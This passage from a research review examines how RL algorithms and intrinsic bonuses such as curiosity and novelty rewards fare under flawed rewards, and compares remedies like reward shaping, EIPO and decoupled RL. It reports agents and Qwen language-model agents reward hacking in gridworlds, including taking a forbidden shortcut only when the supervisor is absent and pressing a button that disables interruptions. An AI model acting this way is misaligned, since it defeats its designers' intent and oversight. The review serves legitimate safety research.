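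Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a simplified model and confirm it in experiments. With the usual equal clipping limits, the upper limit had the stronger effect, and random rewards lowered entropy in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Adding a KL penalty did not remove the effect. In another test, with real rewards, they made four copies of a model partway through an update and varied only the clipping in the next step. The upper limit lowered entropy and the lower limit raised it, whether or not the other was active.

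Researchers disagree about why some models also became better at mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three earlier views. Shao and colleagues credit the upper limit, which favours answers the model already tends to give. Wu and colleagues found signs that Qwen-Math had seen MATH-500 problems before, so the training may only have brought out memorised solutions. Oertell and colleagues attribute the gains to features of the algorithm and the evaluation, and found in their own runs that random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm.

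Chen and colleagues also found gains in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen-Math cannot explain. They agree that clipping lowers entropy but argue that it gives the model no useful learning signal, and that lower entropy alone does not improve answers. Park and colleagues suggest instead that random rewards may mainly lower entropy, which may in turn influence reasoning. The effect of clipping on entropy is therefore better established than any explanation of the higher scores.

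This matters for confidence rewards, which also make a model more certain. If accuracy rises during such training, part of the gain may come from the algorithm rather than the reward. A control run with random rewards would help separate the two.

Clipping's effect on entropy also depends on the starting policy. Before training, one of Park and colleagues' models gave its most likely token a probability of at least 70 per cent in 88 per cent of the states they checked. When they started from an untrained network, whose probabilities were nearly equal, entropy stayed roughly constant. An agent that learns from scratch also starts with nearly equal probabilities, so clipping may not affect its entropy in this way until its policy strongly favours some actions.

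Random grading errors also make a reference penalty effectively stronger. If a grader reverses 20 per cent of its verdicts at random, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.6, so an unchanged KL penalty acts like one 1.67 times as strong under a perfect grader. This may partly explain why random errors can reduce final accuracy when training includes such a penalty, as Gupta and Joshi report. They cite experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues with a KL penalty but no ratio clipping, in which random errors lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points. Clipping can therefore help against random errors, but this is not evidence that it helps against errors the model can learn to exploit.

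### A reference policy for a curious agent

A language model has an obvious reference policy, the model before reinforcement learning, while an agent trained from scratch on curiosity has no comparable starting point. But even for language models, varying the penalty for leaving the reference policy did not stop most of the models that He and colleagues trained on confidence from eventually getting worse.

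An agent's initial random policy is a poor reference policy. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a random agent hardly ever leaves the first room and so earns almost no points. If the true reward is always zero under the reference policy, its correlation with the proxy is undefined and the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues does not apply. The penalty would also discourage exploration, regardless of whether a new room contains a key or a noisy screen. If the random policy spends a millionth of its time in some room and the new policy spends a tenth of its time there, that room alone adds about 10,000 to χ². A room that the random policy never reaches makes χ² infinite if the new policy visits it.

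Laidlaw and colleagues used reference policies that already behaved sensibly. They imitated a model of human driving for traffic control and an existing insulin controller for glucose control. In the pandemic setting they drew partly on strategies that governments had used. For the tomato gridworld they trained the reference policy on the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy could not do, and then made 10 per cent of its actions random.

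Human demonstrations, where they exist, could serve as a reference for a curious agent, but a strong penalty would keep the agent near what the demonstrators did. A policy trained only on extrinsic reward could also serve if that reward is reliable. In sparse-reward tasks, though, this policy may have learned almost nothing, which is why the designer added curiosity. Constrained optimisation of curiosity avoids part of this difficulty by protecting the extrinsic return instead of keeping behaviour close to a reference policy.

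A designer could also update the reference policy as the agent learns, which would leave room for exploration. But the KL limit then applies afresh from each new reference. With a total KL limit of 1, a harmful action whose probability starts at 0.001 can rise to 0.22. If the designer then makes that policy the new reference, the same limit lets the probability rise to 0.88. Unless someone checks each new reference policy before adopting it, the limit restricts only the change since the last reference update, not the total change.

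## Direct comparisons between learning algorithms

To test whether the choice of learning algorithm affects robustness, experimenters have to train different algorithms on the same faulty reward and compare how the agents behave. The few published comparisons use task rewards, so they apply to intrinsic rewards only by analogy. Some compare entirely different algorithms, while others change a single term of an update rule.

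### Two agents, the same loopholes

Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow in their grid environments for one million steps per run. A2C learns on-policy and Rainbow off-policy. In most of these environments, Rainbow explored by making random moves, whose share fell from 100 to 1 per cent. The researchers ran each agent 20 times per environment and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

Both agents learned to step back and forth in the boat race and to stand under the bucket in the tomato environment. A2C's code divided every reward by the largest one the environment could give, but dividing by a constant leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so it cannot remove a loophole. A2C's training objective also included an entropy bonus, which might have protected it, but the bonus was small. Its weight stayed constant in these two environments. With four possible moves, entropy is at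 most 1.39, so even the largest weight, 0.1, added no more than 0.14 per step on a scale where the largest reward was 1.

The two agents also behaved alike in two other environments with incomplete rewards. In one, a supervisor is present in half of all episodes, and the agent loses 30 points if it takes a shortcut in those episodes. Both agents learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. In the other, the agent can reach its goal faster by pushing a box into a position from which the box cannot be moved back, and both agents did so.

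These results show that two very different learners can exploit the loopholes, but not how reliably they do so. If "worst" meant lowest reward, the discarded runs would include any in which an agent failed to find the loophole.

### The off-switch and the whisky

A2C and Rainbow differed in the off-switch environment. The agent walks down a corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. One tile on the way has a 50 per cent chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ends at step 100. A button off the direct route disables this tile. The designer wants the agent to ignore the button, so the performance function counts only episodes without an interruption.

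A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not. If the direct route takes 8 steps and the route past the button takes 12, pressing the button earns 38 points. Going straight earns 42 if the agent gets through and −100 if the tile holds it, which averages −29 because the two outcomes are equally likely.

Leike and colleagues had expected this from a theoretical result by Orseau and Armstrong (2016) on safe interruptibility, the property of neither seeking nor avoiding interruptions. The result applies when an interruption overrides the agent's action. In the corridor, the agent chooses to move left towards the goal, and the interruption makes it move up into a wall instead. Q-learning values a state by its best action, whether or not the agent gets to take that action. It learns that moving up achieves nothing and that moving left leads to the goal, so the interruptions do not lower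 its estimate for the tile, and pressing the button appears to waste steps. A2C learns from what followed its visits to the tile, so the interruptions, which occurred on half of those visits, lower its estimate.

Rainbow's indifference depended on the algorithm recording the move the agent made (up), not the one it chose (left). Otherwise, the interruptions would lower the value the algorithm assigns to moving left and to the tile. The researchers had to change their implementation to record the correct move.

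The same disregard for what actually happens did harm in another environment, where a flask of whisky worth 5 points lies on the way to gold worth 50. Drinking the whisky raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9. If random moves are equally likely in all four directions, the agent then moves towards the gold 32.5 per cent of the time and away from it 22.5 per cent, so it needs about ten times as many steps in a long corridor. From five cells away, it would gain 5 points from the whisky but lose about 45 in extra steps.

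Rainbow drank the whisky, but when the researchers replaced its Q-learning update with a Sarsa update, it learned to walk around the flask. As in the cliff example, only Sarsa's estimates allow for the random moves. This comparison isolates the effect of the update rule better than the one between A2C and Rainbow, because nothing else changed. Rainbow also soon learned to avoid the whisky with its normal setting, which adds up the rewards from three actual steps before relying on an estimate. The researchers reduced the number to one to keep the agent fully off-policy.

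An off-policy update therefore ignores reward the agent loses when it departs from its best policy. This helps when the designer wants the agent to disregard the loss, as with interruptions, but hurts when the loss matters. The update doesn't help the agent recognise a false reward in either case. Q-learning and Sarsa would assign the same value to a noisy screen that gives a bonus at every step, unless random moves kept carrying the agent away from it.

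In another test, a room contains two boxes, and an adversary predicts the agent's next choice from its past choices and puts the reward in the box it is less likely to pick. A2C learned a stochastic policy that chose between the boxes at random, and it did almost as well as possible. Rainbow learned to walk into a wall until a random exploratory move took it to one of the boxes. This stopped working once exploratory moves became rare. Randomness protects the agent here because the adversary has to predict its choices, but a faulty bonus does not depend on predicting them.

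### Language models in the same worlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters to act in text versions of the gridworlds. At each step, for up to 50 steps, the model received the grid as characters and output a move. The prompt did not describe the goal or the rewards. Training used GRPO with a weight of 0.01 on the penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

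Before training, all the models scored far below zero on both the observed reward and the hidden performance measure in the boat race and supervisor environments. The table shows approximate scores late in training for the two largest models. The 14-billion-parameter runs in these environments ended before fully converging.

| Environment and model | Observed reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
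| Boat race, 7 and 14 billion | 22 | 0 |
| Absent supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
| Absent supervisor, 14 billion | 40 | 25 |

In the boat race, the models moved back and forth on one arrow tile, as A2C and Rainbow had done nine years earlier. In the supervisor environment, the 15-point gap is what one would expect if a model took the shortcut in every unsupervised episode, because it would escape a 30-point penalty half the time. The larger model's observed reward was close to the maximum of about 40, which suggests it had also learned to avoid the shortcut when the supervisor was present.

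Çağatan and Zhao attribute these failures to poor exploration, saying that the models find a rewarding strategy immediately and never try the safe one. Judging by their own figures, better exploration would not have helped much. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, sailed proper laps without any training on the task and earned an observed reward of 24, only about 2 points more than the trained models earned by cheating. When the supervisor is absent, the safe route is longer and earns less than the shortcut, so even a learner that had explored everything would have little or no reason to behave as intended.

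The same study changed parts of the learning algorithm while keeping the reward fixed. One test replaced GRPO with GiGPO, a variant that also compares individual moves made from the same position to identify which steps of an episode were useful. The models still learned to take the shortcut. Another test added an entropy bonus. With a weight of 0.01, the models found the same exploits, and with a weight of 0.1, they wrote incoherent text. Few studies test entropy alone under a faulty reward, but this one tried only two weights. Its bonus also randomises words instead of moves, so a model could vary how it phrases its reasoning and still choose the same move every time.

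In the off-switch environment, Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved a good hidden performance score of 41, again without training. However, its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect and deliberately walked onto it. A performance score cannot distinguish this mistake from the indifference to interruptions that the designer wants.

### A game against one's past self

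Krueger and colleagues built an environment that tests whether a learner pursues an incentive that its settings are meant to hide. At each step the agent either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on this action and its previous one:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step, but it lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With a discount factor γ, cooperating is worthwhile if γ > 0.5, so an agent with γ = 0.9 should cooperate, while one with γ = 0 should defect.

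In this test, defecting is the desired behaviour. Cooperation stands for changing the world now to make later rewards easier to get, as when a recommendation system drives away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Setting γ to 0 should hide that incentive. REINFORCE with γ = 0 passed the test by learning to defect.

The researchers then added population-based training, a common way to tune settings such as the learning rate. It runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still used γ = 0, and the rewards were the same, but large populations with frequent replacement often learned to cooperate. Two mechanisms can produce this result:

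1. **A longer horizon.** The selection step compares learners after several rounds. By then, those that cooperated earlier are collecting the benefits, although their own updates ignored them.
2. **Correlation between actions.** A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to have a higher current reward than a habitual defector. Selection on a single round's reward can therefore still favour cooperation.

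To separate the two mechanisms, the researchers replaced population-based selection with a second REINFORCE process that adjusted the learners to raise their total reward over several rounds. This process revealed the incentive only when it covered more than one round, as the first mechanism predicts.

They tested the second mechanism using Q-learning with γ = 0, random moves 10 per cent of the time and no population. If both previous actions were equally common, Q-learning would estimate 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But it averages over its whole history, in which the agent mostly repeats its previous action. Cooperating after cooperating earns 0 and defecting after defecting earns −0.5, so the average for cooperation can equal or exceed the average for defection. In the failed runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07 and the agent cooperated most of the time.

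Across all 30 runs, 10 failed in this way, a lower rate than the three out of five displayed in the main text. Failures occurred only when the researchers gave the agent one artificial memory of a poor result from defecting and set its previous action to cooperation. Otherwise, Q-learning always learned to defect. But the failures persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps.

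*Context swapping* removes the benefit of investing in the future. Several learners train in separate copies of the environment and move to a different copy after every step. If one cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the higher reward, so selection no longer favours the cooperator. With swapping, none of the Q-learning agents cooperated most of the time, and the population-trained learners returned nearly to plain REINFORCE's level of cooperation. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement after every step, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

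Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service where showing an article raises a user's interest in its topic and users who like what they see return more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, it caused larger changes only above 60 per cent accuracy, so the problem was not visible in weak learners. Context swapping hardly affected these changes, perhaps because the copies of the service developed different audiences and a learner could not do well in all of them.

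These experiments are the clearest evidence that changing the learner can change which incentives it pursues, even when the reward stays the same. They also show that the tuning procedure is part of the learner. A designer who uses population-based training to choose β and selects agents by total reward would favour those that collect the most bonus, including any that have found a noisy screen. Selecting by extrinsic reward would avoid this particular pressure.

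### Hacking rates for five algorithms

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) appears to rank algorithms directly by their rates of reward hacking. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes from five algorithms in 15 environments and found reward hacking in 21.3 per cent of them. The study's original text reports the highest rate for A3C (26.4 per cent) and the lowest for SAC (17.8 per cent), and attributes the difference to A3C's aggressive exploration and SAC's conservative updates.

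The mix of environments could explain the whole difference between the algorithms. Hacking occurred in 28.7 per cent of episodes in Atari games, which have a fixed set of actions, and in 16.2 per cent in simulated robot tasks, where actions are continuous. An algorithm that matched these averages would hack in 26.4 per cent of its episodes if 82 per cent of them came from Atari, and in 17.8 per cent if only 13 per cent did. SAC was designed for continuous actions, so an uneven mix is a serious possibility. A fair ranking would compare the algorithms within each environment.

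The larger set of 15,247 episodes gives similar rates, 28.9 per cent for A3C and 19.3 per cent for SAC, but automatic detectors supplied most of its labels. When checked against expert labels, 78.4 per cent of the episodes that the detectors flagged were real cases. The detectors also used different signals for different action spaces, with irregularity in the sequence of actions for games and smoothness of movement for robots. The way an algorithm explores could therefore affect how often the detectors flag it, even if it does not hack more.

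The proposed explanation is also untested. Shihab and colleagues did not train A3C with less exploration or SAC with larger updates. Calling SAC conservative is also odd, since it rewards the policy for randomness and, unlike PPO, does not use a probability ratio to limit updates. Their controlled experiment instead varied the reward across 600 runs, comparing dense with sparse rewards, simple with complex rewards, and close with poor alignment to the true objective. The hacking rate was 31.2 per cent lower with close alignment and 18.7 per cent lower with dense rewards.

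The study's January 2026 revision has a new title and a different emphasis. Its abstract still mentions five algorithms and the 2,156 labelled episodes, but it presents them as a test of a method for detecting hacking and does not rank the algorithms. The original figures justify running a controlled comparison, but they are a poor basis for choosing SAC over A3C.

### The missing experiment

A controlled comparison would give every learner the same faulty intrinsic reward and change one feature at a time. In the noisy-TV example with a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy switches from reaching the goal to watching the screen when β passes 0.016, so an experimenter using this example knows in advance which values of β create an incentive to watch the screen.

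The bonus should at first be a fixed number written into the environment. A learned bonus such as RND changes with the data the agent collects, so two algorithms with the same bonus formula would soon face different rewards. In a later round, experimenters could save the bonus network at regular intervals during one run and give all learners the same sequence of saved networks. The bonus would then fade as a real novelty bonus does, while the reward stayed identical across learners.

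All versions should share one actor-critic program, with the same network, time limits and reward processing. Three features can then be switched on and off independently, and the theory makes a different prediction for each:

| Feature | Change | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus clipping | Limit the screen's 0.5 to 0.1 before multiplying by β | Agents switch to the screen at a β of about 0.08 instead of 0.016 |
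| Entropy regularisation | Penalise divergence from a uniform policy at every step | Agents divide their time more evenly, with no sharp switch |
| Trust-region update | Clip the probability ratio | Agents switch at the same β, but later in training |

The second row uses a divergence penalty because a plain entropy bonus could itself reward the agent for wandering instead of finishing. A separate pair of agents, identical except that one uses a Q-learning update and the other a Sarsa update, would test the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning.

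Each version should run at a range of β values on both sides of the threshold. Tuning β separately for each algorithm would hide the effect, because it could lower β for the algorithms that the screen attracts most. The experimenter should record the extrinsic return, the time spent at the screen and the point in training at which the agent first prefers it. Some runs should begin in front of the screen. If an agent stays there in these runs but never walks to the screen from elsewhere, its apparent resistance in the other runs comes from failing to find the loophole.

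Every version also needs runs without a screen, to distinguish a learner that resists the screen from an incompetent one that ignores both the screen and the goal. The comparison should include all runs, even the worst.

An experimenter needs about 360 independent training runs per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 26.4 and 17.8 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Many episodes from a few runs cannot replace independent runs, because an agent that has learned to hack will do so in episode after episode. Switching three features on and off gives eight combinations, so 100 runs of each combination would provide 400 runs with each feature and 400 without it at each value of β. This is feasible in a small gridworld. The same 800 runs would also show whether the features interact, for example whether clipping the bonus still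 matters once the policy is strongly random.

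## Remedies that change the intrinsic reward or separate it from the task

A designer who cannot tell which learning algorithm would best handle a bonus that may be flawed can change the bonus instead. One approach makes the bonus cancel out over an episode, so that it cannot change which policy is best. Another limits the bonus's influence by comparing the agent with a policy trained on the task reward alone. A third redefines the bonus so that the agent gets no reward for noise.

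### Bonuses that cancel out

Potential-based shaping starts from a potential Φ, a number that the designer assigns to each state. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that passes through the states s₀ to s_N, the discounted sum of these rewards is

Σ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = Σ γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Σ γᵗΦ(sₜ) = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, or if the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

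Suppose the position in front of the noisy screen has a potential of 5 and every other position has a potential of 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent earns 4.95 for stepping in front of the screen and loses 0.05 for each step it stays there. If it watches forever, the discounted losses add up to exactly 4.95.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell and reviews attempts to extend it to exploration bonuses. A novelty bonus does not have the required form, because it depends on the agent's whole history. Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) solves this problem by giving the bonus as usual and subtracting all of it on the last step. If U is the discounted sum of the bonuses so far, the deduction after N steps is U/γᴺ⁻¹. Dividing by γᴺ⁻¹ cancels the discount on that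 step, so the discounted total is zero. Any further bonus increases the deduction by an equal discounted amount, so the agent cannot gain by collecting more. The proof requires that episodes end and that the bonus for a step does not depend on later actions.

The deduction becomes enormous in long episodes. An episode of *Montezuma's Revenge* can last 4,500 steps, so a bonus of 1 on the first step requires a deduction of more than 10¹⁹ on the last. When Forbes and colleagues tried PBIM on this game with PPO and the RND bonus, the agents almost immediately learned to stand still and never scored a point. They ran each of two versions only once, but the failure is unsurprising given the size of the deduction. PBIM had previously helped only in episodes of up to 640 steps.

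Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) takes each bonus back sooner. It allows any schedule that deducts every bonus exactly once and never before the agent has received it. With a delay of one step, the agent receives

Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁/γ

A screen that would otherwise give a bonus of 0.5 at every step then gives 0.5 once and about −0.005 on each later step. A delay of zero removes the bonus, and a delay as long as the episode results in PBIM.

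Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS) adjusts a bonus F only if it would otherwise change the agent's preferences. One critic estimates extrinsic value (V_E and Q_E) and another estimates intrinsic value (V_I). For each action, ADOPS compares the action's total value, Q_E + F + γV_I(s′), with the total value of following the current policy, V_E + V_I.

1. If the action earns less task reward than the policy (Q_E < V_E) but its total value is at least as high, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the total is slightly lower.
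2. If the action earns at least as much task reward as the policy but its total value is lower, ADOPS raises the bonus until the totals are equal.

Suppose an agent with β = 0.1 is standing at the screen, and its current policy is to walk to the goal. Watching for one more step gives a weighted bonus of 0.05, but the delay lowers the extrinsic return by about 0.008, so ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.008. If the agent has never found the goal, however, its estimates of extrinsic value are all zero, so the first rule never applies and the agent still receives the full bonus for watching the screen.

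Forbes and colleagues prove that ADOPS preserves the set of optimal policies. The proof assumes that value estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy if changing one action in one state would give a policy the learner prefers. Unlike PBIM and GRM, ADOPS does not require episodes to end.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, GRM with a one-step delay scored significantly below the unmodified RND bonus over ten runs. An older method, which reduces the weight of the bonus to zero by the middle of training, did well at first, but its score fell as the bonus disappeared and never recovered. All three versions of ADOPS outscored these methods over 20 runs each. Only the version that phases in the correction gradually significantly outscored unmodified RND (p = 0.038). Because three versions were compared, this is fairly weak evidence of an improvement.

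### What an unchanged optimum leaves open

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also trained their MiniGrid agents with GRM versions of state counts, ICM and the entropy bonus. The results were mixed:

- In DoorKey-8x8, GRM delayed the point at which agents reached the maximum reward.
- In DoorKey-16x16, state counts succeeded in six of ten runs with GRM and four without it.
- In RedBlueDoors, state counts succeeded in seven of ten runs with GRM and all ten without it.
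- In FourRooms, the entropy bonus with GRM was the only combination that did not lower the average reward, while GRM made state counts worse at finding the goal.

With ten runs per setting, differences of two or three successes could easily be chance.

GRM also did not bring behaviour closer to that of agents without a bonus. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues report divergence for twelve combinations of bonus and map. The average was 0.59 without GRM and 0.60 with it, and GRM raised the divergence in seven cases and lowered it in five. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of GRM, because they retuned β for some of the GRM agents. For state counts in FourRooms, for example, β was 1 without GRM and 0.05 with it.

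These results do not contradict the theorem, which concerns the best policy and not how an agent learns it. The agent receives a bonus before the deduction, and its critic needs time to learn that the deduction will follow. Until then, the agent may pursue the bonus much as it would without GRM. Two agents can also behave differently after training because neither has reached the optimum, or because several policies are equally good.

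GRM can encourage exploration only while the agent's value estimates are wrong. If the agent predicted every deduction perfectly, every policy would earn the same total bonus, so the bonus would give it no reason to explore. ADOPS avoids part of this problem because it lets agents keep a bonus that favours actions with high task value.

Ordinary features of deep learning can also break the cancellation. Bahrpeyma notes that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, and that features such as replay memories, learned critics and reward normalisation put the guarantee in doubt. For example, if the system divides a bonus of 0.5 by a running scale of 1 when adding it and 0.8 when subtracting it, the deduction is a quarter too large.

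### Making the bonus answer to the task reward

Chen and colleagues' Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) lets the agent pursue a bonus only if doing so does not reduce its task reward. It maximises the combined return under the constraint that the agent earns as much extrinsic reward as the best possible policy would. Because that maximum is not known in advance, EIPO trains a second policy on extrinsic reward alone and uses its return as an estimate.

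A multiplier α enforces the constraint by changing the reward of the mixed policy to

(1 + α)rₑ + βrᵢ

This is equivalent to an intrinsic coefficient of β/(1 + α). Training alternates between two stages and switches when the current one stops making progress:

1. The mixed policy collects experience, and the extrinsic policy learns from it.
2. The extrinsic policy collects experience, and the mixed policy learns from it. EIPO then raises α if it estimates that the mixed policy earns less extrinsic reward than the extrinsic policy, and lowers α if it earns more.

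In the noisy-TV example with β = 0.1, the goal becomes worth more than the screen once α passes about 5. But α rises only if the extrinsic policy does better than the mixed one. If neither policy has found the goal, both get zero extrinsic reward and α does not rise.

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on a version of their corridor map with a single goal at the top. Coloured dots appeared in random places along the corridor in every episode, so they remained novel throughout training. PPO with the RND bonus was distracted by the dots and did worse than PPO without a bonus. EIPO did better than both. Its multiplier fell over roughly the first 500,000 steps, which favoured exploration, and rose after about a million, when the agent had found the goal.

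They then ran 61 Atari games with at least five runs per game, and estimated how likely each method was to outscore PPO without a bonus. The probability was 0.49 for RND and 0.65 for EIPO. EIPO also outscored a version of RND whose bonus shrinks on a fixed schedule, with a probability of 0.59. In some games α fell late in training, so a schedule that only reduces the bonus would have been wrong for them.

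EIPO kept the benefit of exploration in the games where it matters most. On games where RND beats plain PPO, the average score relative to PPO's was 436 for EIPO and 427 for the closest RND baseline, but the confidence intervals are too wide to distinguish the two. Results were less consistent with ICM than with RND, possibly because Chen and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen for RND. Forbes and colleagues also point out that there is no proof that EIPO leaves the best policy unchanged.

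### One policy to explore and another to do the task

Decoupled RL removes the intrinsic bonus from the final policy's reward. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) train an exploration policy on rₑ + βrᵢ and use it to collect all the experience. They train a separate exploitation policy on the same experience, but with only the extrinsic rewards, and the designer then uses this second policy. Africa and Ting similarly leave a language model's grade for its own work out of its reward.

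The exploitation policy learns about actions that another policy chose, so it needs off-policy learning. One version uses DQN. The others use A2C or PPO and multiply each update by the ratio

π_exploit(a|s) / π_explore(a|s)

which gives more weight to actions that the exploitation policy would take more often. When the two policies differ greatly, some ratios become huge and others almost vanish, and learning becomes unstable.

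Schäfer and colleagues used two kinds of environment. In DeepSea, the agent moves down a square grid and must go right at every step to reach the goal. In Hallway, it earns 1 point for reaching a goal in a corridor and another for every ten steps it stays there, and it loses 0.01 for each step right or each step it stays put. The corridors in the table extend as far past the goal as the goal is from the start, so further exploration leads the agent away from its reward. The table shows returns averaged over all of training and five runs. All three decoupled versions used an A2C agent with a count bonus to explore.

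| Agent | DeepSea, 10 rows | DeepSea, 20 rows | Hallway, goal 10 steps away | Hallway, goal 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, no bonus | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| A2C, count bonus | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| PPO, no bonus | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PPO, count bonus | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Decoupled A2C | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Decoupled PPO | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
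| Decoupled DQN | 0.98 | 0.40 | −0.15 | −0.12 |

Decoupling helped in some tasks and hurt in others. Even the good Hallway results fall well short of the optimum. An agent that reaches the nearer goal and then steps back and forth earns 0.85, while one that stays there earns 1.80. At the farther goal, the same two behaviors earn 0.70 and 2.60. Schäfer and colleagues saw many agents stepping back and forth, and suggest that the small penalty for staying put kept these agents from discovering the better policy.

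The table also includes a rare comparison of two learners with the same bonus formula. With the count bonus in the shorter Hallway, A2C scored 0.85 and PPO scored zero. This is weak evidence about resistance to a faulty bonus, because PPO also scored zero without any bonus. PPO scored 0.80 when it learned from experience that A2C had collected, so its main difficulty was finding the reward.

Decoupling is mainly meant to make agents less sensitive to β. In the smallest DeepSea grid, the decoupled A2C and DQN agents came close to the best possible return for almost every β from 0.01 to 100. In Hallway, every method failed when β was very small or very large, and decoupling helped only slightly. The exploitation policy has no incentive to watch a noisy screen, but it can learn only from the data the exploration policy collects, which may never include the goal if the exploration policy spends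 its time at the screen.

Penalising the KL divergence between the exploring policy and the one trained on extrinsic reward made training more stable, but it can also suppress exploration. Chen and colleagues tested an adaptation of Decoupled RL that penalises divergence between these policies. On the games where RND helps, it scored 1.5 on average, against 427 for the closest RND baseline. This fits the concern that a policy trained on extrinsic reward alone is a poor reference where rewards are sparse.

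### Paying for learning instead of surprise

The remedies so far work with any bonus and limit its influence. Three recent bonuses are instead designed to exclude prediction errors that training cannot remove.

**Learning progress.** In the method of Hou and colleagues, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), a model predicts the next observation, and a second network g estimates the logarithm of the squared error that the model would have made before its latest update. The reward is

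rᵢ = g(o, a) − log(current squared error)

where o is the current observation. The reward is positive if the model has improved. On pure noise, the error before and after the update is about the same, so the average reward is close to zero.

Hou and colleagues prove that, for observations with Gaussian noise, an idealised version of the reward is at least a constant times the information gain, and is zero if the gain is zero. A small reward therefore means that there was little to learn, but a large reward does not guarantee that the model learned much.

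In one experiment, agents controlled a simulated car on a hill without a task reward, and their exploration was measured by how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could use an extra control that replaced its observation with random numbers.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 |
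| Disagreement between several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| ICM | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but without noise LPM explored less than ICM and model disagreement. With noise, its lead over disagreement was smaller than the standard deviation between its five runs. In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, LPM reached 1,434 with a flickering wall and 1,340 when an idle action produced a random picture, the best results in both conditions. In Atari games with a score to earn, it did best in four of six comparisons.

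**Distance from the noise floor.** *Curiosity-Critic* rewards the error that the model could still remove. Its reward is

rᵢ = e(s, a) − φ(s, a)

where e is the model's current error and φ is a learned estimate of the error that will remain after training. The network behind φ trains on the error measured just after each model update. It has to learn only how hard a transition is to predict, which is easier than predicting the outcome, so it can identify noise before the model has finished learning. Setting φ to zero gives ordinary prediction error, and replacing φ with the error after a single update gives an early form of learning progress that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991.

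The two rewards can differ greatly for the same transition. If the error has just fallen from 5.2 to 5 and could eventually fall to 1, *Curiosity-Critic* gives a reward of about 4. A reward for the latest improvement is only 0.2, or 0.04 on a logarithmic scale. In the 30 × 30 grid with a noisy half, the *Curiosity-Critic* reward produced a more accurate model than prediction error, visit counts or RND, and produced it faster. The grid had no task, so the experiment does not show whether the agent would neglect one.

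**Conditional information gain.** Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, measure uncertainty by training several models on the same experience and comparing their predictions. On noise, the models all learn to predict the average and come to agree. Their agent plans imagined sequences of 15 steps, and the reward for step t is

rₜ = log(Kₜₜ + σ²d − redundancy)

Here Kₜₜ is the disagreement between the models, σ² is the estimated noise in each of the d numbers that describe a state, and the redundancy is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the plan already cover. Suppose the disagreement is 4 and the noise term is 1. The first visit to a place gives a reward of log 5, or 1.61. An identical second visit has a redundancy of 4²/5 = 3.2, so its reward is only log 1.8, or 0.59.

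Joseph and colleagues tested methods on twelve tasks, with five runs per task and no task rewards during training. CIG was the only method among the best on all twelve. In one maze with many rooms, it solved the task about ten times as often as Plan2Explore, which uses model disagreement without the redundancy term. In another maze, a method that rewards varied states succeeded about twice as often as CIG. When the researchers added a noisy TV to the mazes, methods that didn't use several models almost stopped succeeding, while CIG and Plan2Explore still succeeded. The resistance to noise therefore seems to come mainly from comparing models, which Plan2Explore already did.

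### Can an agent manipulate learning progress?

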